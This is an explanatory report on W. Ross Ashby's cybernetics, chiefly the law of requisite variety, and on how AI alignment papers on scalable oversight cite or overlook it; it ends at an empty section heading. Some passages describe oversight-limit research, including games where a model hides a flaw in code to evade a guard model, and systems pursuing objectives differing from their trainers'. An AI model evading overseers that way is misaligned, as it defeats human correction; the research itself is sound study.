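# How AI alignment writers have used, and overlooked, the cybernetics of W. Ross Ashby

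## Who was Ashby, and which of his ideas concern AI alignment?

William Ross Ashby (1903–1972) was an English psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, the general study of control and communication in animals and machines. He worked mostly in British mental hospitals and ended his career at the University of Illinois. AI alignment is the research field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as the people responsible for them intend, including systems that may become more capable than those people. The field took shape decades after Ashby's death, and its writers cite him mainly for two results about regulation, the law of requisite variety and the good regulator theorem. They make much less use of his ideas of ultrastability and the intelligence amplifier, although both are relevant to problems that alignment researchers work on.

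### Life and works

Ashby read zoology at Cambridge, trained in medicine at St Bartholomew's Hospital in London, and from 1930 worked as a clinical psychiatrist for the London County Council. In 1936 he moved to St Andrew's Hospital in Northampton as a pathologist. His own list of appointments, the *Autobiography* (1972), gives his post from 1947 to 1959 as director of research at Barnwood House, a private mental hospital in Gloucester. His daughter, Jill Ashby, recalls in *Biography* that the hospital first hired him as a research biochemist to study the enzymes involved in electroconvulsive therapy, so he may have become director a little later. After leaving Barnwood House, he ran the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol for a year, unhappily by her account, because he was no administrator. According to the University of Illinois Archives, the university offered him a chair in 1960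 at the instigation of Heinz von Foerster, a fellow cybernetician, though Ashby's own list dates the post from 1961. He held it, in the departments of biophysics and electrical engineering, until he retired in 1970.

For a long time Ashby pursued his theoretical work privately. In May 1928, while still a medical student, he began a journal about how the brain might work, and he kept it up for the rest of his life. Jill Ashby writes that he regarded it as unconnected with his daily duties. Readers can trace several of the ideas relevant to this report through the journal, which the W. Ross Ashby Digital Archive (2008) has put online. In October 1952 he noted that a regulator needs variety, and by the following February he had a proof of what became the law of requisite variety.

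Ashby was a founding member of the Ratio Club, a circle of young British researchers that also included Alan Turing. In the notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, Cosma Shalizi writes that Ashby influenced the economist Herbert Simon, the management theorist Stafford Beer and the biologist Stuart Kauffman, among others, and that there is still no proper biography of him.

Asaro's *Bibliography* (1999) lists well over a hundred publications by Ashby, beginning with one on a device for measuring the conductivity of blood serum. Five of them contain the ideas that concern AI alignment.

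Ashby's first book, *Design for a Brain*, appeared in 1952, with a revised edition in 1960. Physiologists had shown that the brain resembles a machine, and psychologists had shown that animals behave adaptively, but some scientists thought these findings were incompatible. Ashby set out to show what sort of machine could behave adaptively, and his answer was the principle of ultrastability.

*An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) is a textbook for biologists and social scientists that requires only elementary algebra. Its eleventh chapter presents the law of requisite variety. Ashby published *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956) in *Automata Studies*, a volume edited by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958), he related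 his law to Shannon's theorem about removing noise from a message and considered what it implied for regulating extremely complex systems. He wrote the last of the five, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), with Roger Conant, an information engineer at Illinois.

Ashby wrote most of this with patients in mind. In the preface to the 1956 textbook, he said he wanted to find the principles by which a doctor might restore normal function to a sick organism "of fearful complexity". The exception is the paper on the intelligence amplifier, in which he worried that society had become too complicated for its members to understand and proposed building a machine to help.

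### What cybernetics studies

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener defined cybernetics as "the science of control and communication, in the animal and the machine". Ashby adopted the definition and shortened it to the art of steersmanship. He taught cybernetics as the study of ways of behaving, whatever the thing that behaves is made of. A cybernetician studying an oscillation does not much care whether it is in the position of a point on a wheel or the voltage in a circuit.

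The cybernetician starts with everything a system could do and asks why it does only some of those things. Ashby's example was a fertilised egg that grows into a rabbit. A biochemist can explain where the egg gets the energy to grow. Ashby took the energy for granted and asked why the egg should become a rabbit, when a dog, a fish or a tumour were also conceivable. This habit of counting possibilities connects his work to information theory, in which the information a message carries depends on how many other messages the sender might have sent.

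This abstraction lets Ashby's ideas apply to many kinds of system. Engineers described an automatic pilot in one vocabulary and anatomists described the cerebellum in another, which made it hard to see what the two had in common. Ashby wanted a single set of terms for both. If he could prove a result about regulators in those terms, it would hold for a thermostat, a nervous system or a government. It would also hold for a group of people supervising an AI system, if that case fits the definitions.

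Ashby gave two warnings about that proviso. He wrote that deciding which part of a real system counts as the disturbance and which as the regulator takes care, and that a boundary that looked right at first may have to move. He also insisted that possibilities belong to a set that somebody has chosen to count, and that one object can supply several such sets. He suggested that when two arguments about the same object seem to contradict each other, it is often because they refer to different sets.

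### The regulated room

Ashby's scheme for regulation has four parts, all present in a heated living room. Suppose a family wants the room to stay between 19 and 21 °C.

The temperature is the essential variable. Ashby took the idea from physiology, where an animal stays alive only as long as quantities such as its blood volume remain within limits. In a machine or an institution, an essential variable is whatever must stay within limits for the system to count as working. A disturbance is an event, such as a frost or an open window, that would push the temperature out of the acceptable range if nothing responded to it. The regulator is whatever chooses the responses, here a thermostat that switches a heater between settings. The environment is everything the regulator has to take as given, such as the size of the room, the thickness of the walls, and the rate at which glass loses heat. The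 environment determines what temperature results from each combination of disturbance and response.

Since the environment does no more than turn pairs into outcomes, one can write it out as a table, and Ashby did so. For the living room, with invented numbers, the table might look like this:

| | Heater off | Heater low | Heater high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild evening | 20 °C | 24 °C | 28 °C |
| Frosty night | 16 °C | 20 °C | 24 °C |
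| Frosty night, window open | 12 °C | 16 °C | 20 °C |

Ashby presented the process as a game. The disturbance moves first and picks a row of a table. The regulator, knowing the row, picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. In this room the regulator can always win by answering the three rows with off, low and high. Without the high setting, it loses whenever there is a frost and the window is open, however well the designer has programmed the other two settings.

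The better such a regulator works, the less a person can learn about the weather outside from the room's temperature. Ashby made this his general test of regulators, saying that a good one blocks the flow of variety from the disturbances to the essential variables. Thick walls would block some of it passively, as a tortoise's shell does. He was more interested in active defence, and compared it to a fencer without armour who survives by watching his opponent and parrying each thrust.

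Active defence requires information, and the source of that information matters. An ordinary thermostat measures the temperature of the room itself, so the room must cool slightly before the heater comes on. Conant and Ashby called this error-controlled regulation and thought it inferior because it always leaves some variation in the outcome. A thermostat with an outdoor sensor could respond to the frost before the room cooled at all. This second kind of regulation, which works from the cause of the disturbance, can in principle be perfect.

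Someone in the living room also chose the 20 °C setting. Ashby treated this person separately, as the controller, and pointed out that a good regulator greatly benefits the controller. If the thermostat can hold any temperature in any weather, whoever sets the dial has complete control over the room's temperature. Ashby specified, though, that the regulator must obey the controller. That condition is harmless for a thermostat but close to the whole problem in alignment research, because researchers worry that a capable AI system might pursue something other than what its users set.

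An AI system can therefore fill more than one role in Ashby's scheme. One writer may treat the human overseers as the regulator and the AI system's behaviour as the source of disturbances. Another may treat the AI system as the regulator, with people setting its target. Both readings are legitimate, but any limit that Ashby's results place on regulators applies to the overseers in the first and to the AI system in the second.

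### Four ideas

Ashby used "variety" to mean the number of distinguishable states or actions in a set, often expressed as a logarithm in bits. British traffic lights show four combinations of red, yellow and green, so they have a variety of four, or two bits. By the law of requisite variety, the variety of a regulator's responses limits how far it can reduce the variety of outcomes. The heater without its high setting failed because it had only two responses to three disturbances, each of which needed a different response.

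The law naturally interests people who work on scalable oversight, the search for ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check unaided. One way is to have one AI system criticise the output of another, and another is to break a large task into pieces small enough for a person to judge. If an AI system can do more kinds of things than its overseers can distinguish and respond to, the law appears to limit what the overseers can achieve. That limit depends on what counts as a disturbance and how many outcomes are acceptable.

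The good regulator theorem concerns what a regulator must be like inside. Conant and Ashby summarised it in their title, but they wrote in the introduction that the conclusion needs qualifications, and the theorem they proved covers only regulators that are as successful as possible and no more complicated than necessary. They hoped it would give brain science a theoretical basis, since a brain that regulates well for its owner's survival would have to model its surroundings. Researchers in agent foundations, a branch of alignment research that looks for mathematical accounts of agents, goals and world models, have a similar interest. A world model is the internal representation a system uses to predict its surroundings. A proof that every effective regulator contains a model of what it regulates would give these researchers reason to expect one inside any sufficiently capable AI system.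 Whether the theorem supports that expectation depends largely on what Conant and Ashby meant by "model".

A system is ultrastable if it changes its own internal settings when an essential variable leaves its limits, and stops changing them when it finds settings that hold. Suppose an electrician has wired the thermostat backwards, so that it heats a warm room and stays off in a cold one. An ordinary thermostat would keep doing this indefinitely. Once the temperature passed a limit, an ultrastable one would try other wiring, at random if necessary, and keep the first arrangement that brought the room back into range. Di Paolo (2006), in lecture slides on Ashby, describes the mechanism as a second feedback, which acts on the system's parameters. Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to demonstrate the principle, and stressed that its designer had not foreseen in detail the settings on which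 it came to rest. People who train AI systems today are in a comparable position, because they choose the measure of success and an automatic process finds the settings.

The intelligence amplifier starts from Ashby's view that intelligence tests measure selection, which means picking the appropriate few out of many possibilities. Ashby proposed a machine that would perform more selection than its designer had put into it, much as a man shovelling coal into a furnace can drive a factory with far more power than his muscles supply. The designers could be, in his words, "quite averagely human", and the machine would work on problems beyond any human intellect. Of the four ideas, this is the closest to the situation that worries alignment researchers, in which people of ordinary ability have to direct something more capable than themselves. Ashby thought that it could be done and that construction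 could start at once.

Which of these ideas have alignment writers taken up, who took them up, and how closely do their versions match what Ashby wrote?

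## How often do alignment papers cite Ashby?

Alignment researchers hardly ever cite Ashby in their best-known papers. Six of these papers, published between 2016 and 2025, list 344 references in total, and none is to work by Ashby or his fellow cyberneticist Norbert Wiener.

### Six reference lists

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is the earliest of the six, and later writers treat it as a starting point. It describes five research problems concerning accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) calls the 2016 classification "commonly cited", and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still credits Amodei and colleagues with the problem of scalable oversight.

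Two papers proposed ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggested having AI systems argue against each other while a person judges. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) suggested that a person break a hard question into easier ones, give those to copies of an AI system, and combine the answers. The system then learns to produce the combined answer by itself, and the process repeats with harder questions.

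*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) examines what happens if training produces a system that itself searches for ways to reach an objective, and that objective differs from the one its trainers used. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) tests whether people can answer difficult questions with the help of a chat assistant they know is unreliable. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) estimates how the chance of successful oversight falls as the overseen system becomes more capable relative to its overseer.

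These subjects are close to Ashby's. Four of the papers are about how a weaker party can keep a stronger one in check, a problem to which the law of requisite variety might apply. Hubinger and colleagues wrote about an automatic process that, like the homeostat, finds settings its designers did not choose.

| Paper | Year | References | Dated 1970 or earlier | Oldest | By Ashby | By Wiener |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
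| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | 2016 | 170 | 8 | 1923 | 0 | 0 |
| *AI safety via debate* | 2018 | 33 | 0 | 1987 | 0 | 0 |
| *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* | 2018 | 24 | 0 | 2000 | 0 | 0 |
| *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* | 2019 | 35 | 0 | 1997 | 0 | 0 |
| *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* | 2022 | 31 | 0 | 1980 | 0 | 0 |
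| *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* | 2025 | 51 | 3 | 1824 | 0 | 0 |

Six zeros are weaker evidence than they look. If 39% of all alignment papers cited Ashby, a random sample of six would still miss him about one time in twenty (0.61^6 ≈ 0.05). These six are instead prominent papers, chosen because other researchers build on them, and they come from a small circle. Amodei co-wrote four of them and Christiano three. The two 2018 papers cite each other, and the three later papers in the table cite both. If the people in that circle happened not to have read Ashby, several of these papers could omit him for that same reason.

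The selection also leans towards machine learning and oversight. It contains no survey, textbook or policy report, and nothing written mainly for agent foundations, where readers of the good regulator theorem are likely to be. It is therefore a better test of whether oversight researchers cite the law of requisite variety than of whether anyone in alignment cites the theorem.

### What else is missing

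Ashby's absence is also less remarkable given that neither Alan Turing nor Claude Shannon appears as an author in the 344 entries. Shannon's absence doesn't show that machine learning researchers neglect him. They use his measure of information all the time, but it is so well known that people seldom cite a source for it. The same might be true of Ashby's law, but only if these researchers knew it about as well as Shannon's measure, which seems unlikely.

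A simpler explanation is that alignment papers cite very little work as old as Ashby's. Conant and Ashby published the good regulator theorem in 1970, and all of Ashby's other relevant works are older. Only 11 of the 344 entries date from 1970 or earlier. Four of the six lists contain nothing from before 1980, so they leave out every other author of Ashby's generation too.

This explanation doesn't work for the other two lists. Amodei and colleagues cited work as old as a 1923 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman, which they included for its relevance to counterfactual reasoning, or reasoning about what would have happened had the world been different. They cited four econometrics papers published between 1949 and 1959, and credited econometrics with most of the work on models that describe only part of a situation. They also cited Ray Solomonoff's theory of inductive inference, published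 in two parts in 1964, and a 1969 paper on the philosophy of AI by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes. McCarthy was one of the two editors who had published Ashby's paper on the intelligence amplifier.

Engels and colleagues cited even older work, mostly on games. Their three oldest references are an 1824 German manual for playing war games, a 1901 article on the mathematics of Nim, and Arpad Elo's 1967 account of his system for rating chess players. In both papers, the authors were willing to use old work when they saw a purpose for it, so evidently they either saw none for Ashby's or did not know it.

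### Regulation without cybernetics

Some of what Ashby studied reaches alignment papers through control engineering. Amodei and colleagues cite a book on H-infinity control, a method that treats the controller and the disturbance as opponents in a game, much as Ashby did. They also discuss reachability analysis, in which a system may pursue its task only while a known, cautious policy could still return it to a safe region. Ashby's essential variables similarly have to stay within limits whatever else the system does. But on reachability they cite engineers' work from 1999 and 2005, not Ashby.

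*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) takes a similar approach. It distinguishes two terms that people often confuse: control, which acts before or during a system's operation to prevent failures, and oversight, which works afterwards or at the level of management and policy, and often relies on detecting and correcting failures. It cites Kalman (1960) and Lin (1974) for the point that one can control a system only if one knows the system and receives enough feedback from it. It concludes that if the context changes, or nobody has constrained what an AI system may do, designing controls to limit its failures will be impossible. This claim about the limits of regulation draws on a source from Ashby's own period but does not depend on Ashby's work.

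One of Manheim and Homewood's examples, a factory where human inspectors reject bad products from an automated production line, comes closer to Ashby. They point out that a manager may describe this as a machine with people overseeing it or as one larger system that includes the people, and that the choice can affect how the factory is run. Ashby had warned that drawing the boundary between a regulator and what it regulates requires care. It is hard to tell from the resemblance whether their idea comes from his, because anyone who thinks for long about inspectors and production lines might arrive at it.

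The closest parallel is in the paper by Engels and colleagues, who had language models play four games in which a player called Houdini tries to get away with something and a player called Guard tries to stop it. In one game, Houdini hides a flaw in a computer program and Guard has to say whether the program contains one. Formally, each round has a context, an action by Houdini, a response by Guard and a result, which is a win for one of them. Guard knows both the context and Houdini's action when responding.

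The single-turn games match Ashby's scheme almost exactly. Houdini's actions would be the rows of his table, Guard's responses the columns, and each cell would hold one of two outcomes. In the longer games Houdini also reacts to what Guard has done, which complicates the table. Ashby counted the moves available to each side, whereas Engels and colleagues rated each model's skill on the scale used for chess players and fitted curves to show how skill in each game rose with general ability.

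Their results suggest that counting might have been worth trying too. For an overseer 400 points weaker than the system it oversees, they estimated a success rate of 51.7% in debate but only 9.4% in the war game. The gap in general ability is the same in both, so the difference must come from the games themselves. A reader of Ashby would probably have asked whether it comes from how many useful responses each game allows the overseer, since Ashby's law is about that kind of quantity. The published figures aren't enough to answer this, because the games differ in several other ways.

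### The field's account of its predecessors

Papers usually include a few paragraphs on earlier work, which show where researchers think their subject began. Amodei and colleagues named several neighbouring communities, including engineers who verify the safety of physical systems such as aircraft collision avoidance, and two organisations that studied the long-term risks of AI, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The earliest call for AI safety research they mentioned came more than twenty years after Ashby's death, in a 1994 paper by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, who wanted to formalise Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot must not harm a human being.

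Hubinger and colleagues discussed seven related lines of research, from systems that learn how to learn to methods for verifying what a trained system will do, but cybernetics was not among them. Accounts of scalable oversight cover an even shorter history. Engels and colleagues began their list of methods with proposals from 2018, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* traces the problem to 2016. A newcomer relying on these accounts would have little reason to suspect that anyone had worked on the subject in the 1950s.

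Five of the six papers cite Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the dangers of machines that surpass human intelligence, which makes it the closest they have to a common source. None of the six cites Ashby or Wiener, who gave cybernetics its name. This counts against the explanation that alignment writers cite Wiener because he is famous and forget Ashby because he is obscure.

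### Influence that reference lists miss

A reference list can leave out people the authors had in mind. Engels and colleagues name Turing in their discussion as someone who expected people to lose control of very powerful machines by default, but their reference list includes nothing by him.

A larger omission is forum writing. Much alignment writing appears first, or only, on websites where researchers post essays and argue in the comments. A writer there may invoke the law of requisite variety in a single sentence without a reference, and a count of citations misses it. Papers often cite forum posts. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which studies whether a weaker AI model can usefully train a stronger one, cites at least six posts from the Alignment Forum, the best known of these sites. One is by John Wentworth, who has also worked on repairing the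 good regulator theorem, though the cited post is a different essay. Bowman and colleagues and Hubinger and colleagues cite forum posts as well. These researchers clearly don't require a source to have appeared in a journal, so they could have cited a good informal essay on Ashby.

Some alignment writers do cite Ashby formally. Yampolskiy, Murfet, and Chin and colleagues draw on him when discussing whether people can oversee advanced AI. Amodei and colleagues, whose paper is in the table, cite two of Yampolskiy's earlier works, one on how to contain a powerful AI system and one on the security of the goals that programmers give it.

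## What does the law of requisite variety say?

The law of requisite variety limits how far a regulator can reduce the number of different outcomes, given how many disturbances it faces and how many responses it has. Ashby derived it in chapter 11 of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* by counting cells in a table. His argument depends on a condition that later statements of the law often omit.

### Counting outcomes

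The law concerns the game from the heated living room, in which the disturber picks a row of a table and the regulator sees the row, then picks a column. At first one can say very little about how well the regulator will do, because a table can contain anything. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler expects one of three guests. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry, while the cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. Sherry suits both men and gin suits Mrs B, so two drinks are enough for three guests.

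To get a theorem, Ashby excluded tables that make the game this easy. He required that no outcome appear twice in the same column, so if the regulator sticks to one response, every disturbance leads to a different outcome. The living room meets this condition because any one heater setting gives a different temperature in each of the three kinds of weather.

Under the condition, each outcome can appear only once in a column. A regulator with three columns can therefore get the same outcome in at most three rows, and in a fourth row the outcome must be different. In general, if there are r disturbances and c responses, and every disturbance eventually occurs, there will be at least r/c different outcomes.

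A clock with only an hour hand illustrates the law. The disturber sets the hand to any of the twelve hours. The regulator sees the hand and can leave it alone, turn it back one hour or turn it back two. The condition holds because the same turn always moves different starting hours to different final hours. With 12 disturbances and 3 responses, at least 12/3 = 4 outcomes must remain. The regulator can achieve four by leaving the hand alone if it is on 12, 3, 6 or 9, and otherwise turning it back to the last of these it passed. To bring the hand to 12 every time, the regulator would need twelve responses, from no turn to a turn of eleven hours.

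The law sets a minimum number of outcomes, but a regulator may leave more than that even with the best play. It needs the right responses as well as enough of them. Ashby's illustration has nine rows and three columns, so the minimum is three outcomes, but the letters in his table are arranged so that the best choice of cells still leaves five. In another of his tables, the regulator has four moves but can never produce the outcome c, because c does not appear in the table.

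### Logarithms and entropy

Ashby preferred to measure variety in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction. If V_D, V_R and V_O are the varieties of the disturbances, responses and outcomes, then

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R.

For the clock, the disturbances have a variety of about 3.58 bits and the responses about 1.58 bits. The minimum variety of the outcomes is the difference between these, which is exactly 2 bits, or four outcomes. For a given set of disturbances, only more variety in the responses can lower this minimum. Ashby's phrase for this was "variety can destroy variety".

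Counting gives the same weight to a disturbance that happens every day and one that happens once a century. Ashby therefore gave a second proof using entropy, Shannon's measure of the average uncertainty about which state will occur. If the clock's hand starts at 12 89% of the time and at each other hour 1% of the time, its starting position has an entropy of about 0.9 bits, compared with 3.6 bits if all the hours are equally likely.

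Write H(D), H(R) and H(O) for the entropies of the disturbance, the response and the outcome, and H(R|D) for the uncertainty about the response that remains once one knows the disturbance. The condition on the table becomes H(O|R) ≥ H(D|R), meaning that to someone who knows the response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. There are two ways to write the joint entropy of disturbance and response:

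H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R).

Replacing H(D|R) with H(O|R), which is at least as large, gives

H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(O|R) ≤ H(R) + H(O).

The last step holds because knowing the response can't make the outcome more uncertain on average. Rearranging,

H(O) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R).

The term H(R|D) measures how much of the regulator's behaviour is unrelated to the disturbance. If the disturbance completely determines the response, the term is zero and the floor is H(D) − H(R), which matches the counting form. If the regulator chooses at random, H(R|D) equals H(R), the two cancel, and the floor stays at H(D). A regulator that turned the clock's hand back by a random number of hours could have all twelve responses and still achieve nothing. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry on the cybernetics website Principia Cybernetica Web, begins by stating that a control system with a larger variety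 of actions can compensate for a larger variety of perturbations. It later adds that each disturbance needs an appropriate counteraction, and the opening statement would be wrong without that condition.

Which form is more useful depends on whether the concern is average uncertainty or rare outcomes. When the hand starts at 12 on 89% of occasions, average uncertainty is low even before the regulator acts. But by the counting form, a regulator with three responses will eventually leave the hand in at least four places, and if one of those is disastrous, low average uncertainty does not prevent it.

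### Disturbances that have the same effect

Suppose the clock is now connected to three bells, and all that matters is which one rings. The first rings if the hand comes to rest at 12, 3, 6 or 9, the second if it rests at 1, 4, 7 or 10, and the third if it rests at 2, 5, 8 or 11. The twelve disturbances now fall into three groups of four, and within each group they have identical effects whatever the regulator does. Three responses are enough to ring the first bell every time. The regulator can respond as before, because turning the hand back to 12, 3, 6 or 9 always rings that bell.

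The clock and the regulator are no better than before. The number of outcomes fell from four to one because somebody decided that fewer differences matter. Ashby covered such cases in a short extension of the theorem. If the same outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the minimum number of outcomes falls to r/(kc), or in logarithms

V_O ≥ V_D − log k − V_R.

With the bells, k is 4, and 12/(4 × 3) = 1.

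A regulator can also succeed with fewer responses if more outcomes are acceptable. If the owner of the original clock accepts the hand at 12, 3, 6 or 9, a regulator with three responses succeeds completely, although four outcomes remain. For Ashby, regulation was necessarily imperfect only when the regulator could not reduce the variety of outcomes to that of the acceptable set.

Most disputes about applying the law, including those about whether people can oversee AI systems, depend on how many of the disturbances need different responses. Comparing how many things a system and its regulator can each do doesn't answer that question. Switching off the electricity at the mains stops every appliance in a house, whatever each was doing, so a single response is enough if the goal is only to stop them. If the household needs to turn off a faulty heater but keep the oven on to cook dinner, more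 of the differences between outcomes matter, and it needs more than the mains switch.

### The regulator as a channel

Ashby also put the law in terms of communication, saying that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel. Information about the disturbance has to reach the regulator, and the regulator's choice has to affect the environment. A bottleneck at either end limits regulation. Ashby's examples include a driver who cannot see clearly through a wet windscreen and a ship whose rudder has stuck.

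Ashby set an exercise about a general facing ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general's intelligence comes from ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day in a code that carries two bits a letter. Together they deliver 576,000 bits a day, but the enemy can produce ten million, so even a gifted general can't achieve complete regulation. Perfect intelligence wouldn't be enough either, because the general can dictate only 500 bits of orders a minute for twelve hours a day, or 360,000 bits. These sums assume that every difference in the enemy's movements calls for a different order. A real general would probably doubt that, since one order to hold a bridge may suit thousands of different movements.

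The channel form links the law to the tenth theorem in Shannon's theory of communication. Suppose noise corrupts a message, and a second line carries corrections to the receiver. Shannon proved that the amount of noise the corrections can remove is at most the second line's capacity. In Ashby's translation, the noise is the disturbance and the correction line is the regulator. The message is constant, like the temperature a perfect thermostat would maintain, so it has zero entropy.

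### Regulation by error

The information may also arrive too late. An ordinary thermostat, for example, detects a frost only once the room has begun to cool. Ashby showed in chapter 12 of the textbook that a regulator guided only by error, as this one is, can never be perfect.

The informal reason is that a regulator that succeeds loses its information about the disturbance. If the thermostat held the room perfectly constant, the temperature would not reflect the weather, and the thermostat would have nothing to respond to. The result is stronger in the table game, where a regulator whose response depends only on the outcome cannot remove any variety. If two different disturbances led to the same outcome, they would have received the same response, so that outcome would appear twice in one column, which the condition forbids. Each disturbance must therefore lead to a different outcome.

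Thermostats work in practice because a room cools gradually, so a small early error triggers the response that prevents a large one. Ashby gave the example of a land animal, which can pass through many degrees of dehydration before it dies of thirst. If it finds water halfway through, its regulation has been imperfect but has kept it alive. Regulation by error is therefore useful where mistakes come in degrees and the early ones are mild, but it gives no protection where the first mistake is fatal.

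### Touchette and Lloyd's bound

More than forty years after the textbook, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a similar limit for any system whose state a controller wants to make less uncertain. They compared a controller that acts without looking at the system (open-loop control) with one that looks first (closed-loop control), and found that

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

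The left side is the reduction in the system's entropy that a controller can achieve if it observes the system before acting. ΔH_open is the most it could achieve without observing the system, and I(X;C) is the mutual information between the system's state and the controller's, or the number of bits the controller has gathered about the system. Each bit gathered therefore allows at most one extra bit of entropy reduction. Mutual information also appears in Ashby's proof, as H(R) − H(R|D).

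Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example has a system with two states, like a light switch, and a controller that can either leave it alone or flip it. Flipping the switch doesn't help a person who can't tell which way it is set, but a person who can see it has one bit of information and can make sure it always ends up off. If there were also a button that turned the light off whatever the switch's position, nobody would need to look. The term ΔH_open allows for such buttons, as log k does in Ashby's extension. If no action merges different states into one, the term is at best zero and the controller can rely only on its information.

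Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, tested the bound on a simulated chaotic system in which every action the controller can take drives neighbouring states further apart. ΔH_open is then negative, so the controller needs information just to keep entropy from rising. For one target value, the theory implies that the controller cannot hold the system within a band narrower than about 1.5 times the smallest interval its sensor can distinguish. The simulations, each based on about 10,000 trajectories, came close to the predicted limit for all four targets and never beat it. When random noise blurred the sensor's readings instead, the same controller fell well short of the limit.

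*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) makes explicit that the bound applies to a single round of looking and acting. A controller with many rounds can therefore remove more uncertainty in total. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the result to a wider class of cost functions. For controllers that act continuously, *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (2026) relates the rate at which the controller uses information to the entropy rate of the system's passive dynamics, which don't depend on the controller.

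This line of work draws little on Ashby directly. Touchette and Lloyd's first paper doesn't cite him, and their longer one cites his textbook only as one of several works that describe controllers as systems that gather and use information.

### Is the law a tautology?

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, argued that Ashby's concept is "a limited tautology" rather than a generally applicable law. On this view, people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of phenomena that contradict it, and may miss options when they design controllers. Dewhurst accepted that requisite variety offers one strategy among others and may suit some situations.

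Ashby had already conceded part of this. He wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment" and compared it to the fact that four objects can form a square while three cannot. He also thought it trite in simple cases. If a press photographer has twenty subjects that each require a different exposure and focus, the camera obviously needs at least twenty settings. It is fair to call the law a tautology if that means it follows from definitions and arithmetic, but every theorem is a tautology in that sense.

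A statement of that kind can still show that something is impossible. Similar counting proves that no program can shorten every computer file without losing some of the contents, so we can reject an inventor's claim to have written one without testing it. In the same way, a manufacturer who promises to hold the living room at exactly 20 °C in all three kinds of weather with only two heater settings must be wrong, and better software cannot help. Arithmetic can't establish whether the table describes the real room. Someone has to measure that, and if the measurements are wrong, the conclusion may be too.

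The word "limited" is the more serious criticism. The simple form of the law fails without Ashby's condition, and a designer who forgets this may look for more heater settings when thicker walls would have made a frost and a mild evening feel the same indoors. Dewhurst was presumably worried about missed options like this. The criticism applies more to careless users of the law than to Ashby, who included the number k in his theorem and counted a tortoise's shell as a way of blocking disturbances.

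Ashby was not always so careful, though. He claimed that, by the law, Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power", and added that the future would have to test the claim. The theorem needs no such test, but his use of one man's capacity as the input does. The right figure depends on whether the police and the party count as part of the regulator, and on how many different disturbances a single decree could settle. His own later chapters describe ways for a limited regulator to get help.

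### "As complex as what it controls"

People often shorten the law to the claim that a controller must be at least as complex as what it controls. In *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization*, Gershenson (2014) puts it almost in those words and credits Yaneer Bar-Yam with noticing in 2004 that one can treat variety as a synonym for complexity.

A regulator can be much simpler than the system it regulates. The air in a living room has more possible arrangements of molecules than anyone could write down, yet a thermostat with three settings can control its temperature. The thermostat needs only enough settings for the disturbances that call for different responses, and fewer if the family will accept a range of temperatures.

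Gershenson reasons that if the controlled system has ten states, the controller needs enough variety to respond appropriately to each of them. Gershenson's example is an industrial robot that installs four types of screw and so has to tell four situations apart. That is right if each type needs a different tool, but if one screwdriver fits two of the types, the robot needs only three responses.

The word "complexity" is a further problem. Gershenson defines it as the product of emergence and self-organisation, so it is high in systems that are partly orderly and partly unpredictable, and lowest in systems that are completely one or the other. A clock hand that is equally likely to start at any of the twelve hours has as much variety as twelve positions allow, but its complexity is at the minimum because its position is completely unpredictable. Ashby's proof is about variety, so it does not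 support a law about complexity as Gershenson defines it.

The slogan persists in recent papers, sometimes beside a more careful statement. *Exploring Core and Periphery Precepts in Biological and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) first requires a regulator's output to have at least as much variety as the input to the system it regulates. It then gives a formal definition closer to Ashby's, in which the minimum variety of outcomes for given disturbances decreases only if the regulator's variety increases. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025) requires the regulator to have the same number of states as the system. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which applies cybernetics to AI agents, gives one version in terms of channel capacity and another in terms of size, which holds that a regulator with fewer states than its environment cannot neutralise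 every disturbance. But the clock with three bells has twelve starting positions, and a regulator with three responses neutralises all of them.

A regulator can still fail if its variety matches or exceeds its environment's, although Gershenson concludes that systems will be viable if they are more complex than their environment. For example, a regulator that turned the clock's hand back by a random number of half-hours would have twenty-four responses to twelve disturbances, but it would make the time on the clock harder to predict than if it did nothing.

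## How have alignment writers used the law to argue about human oversight?

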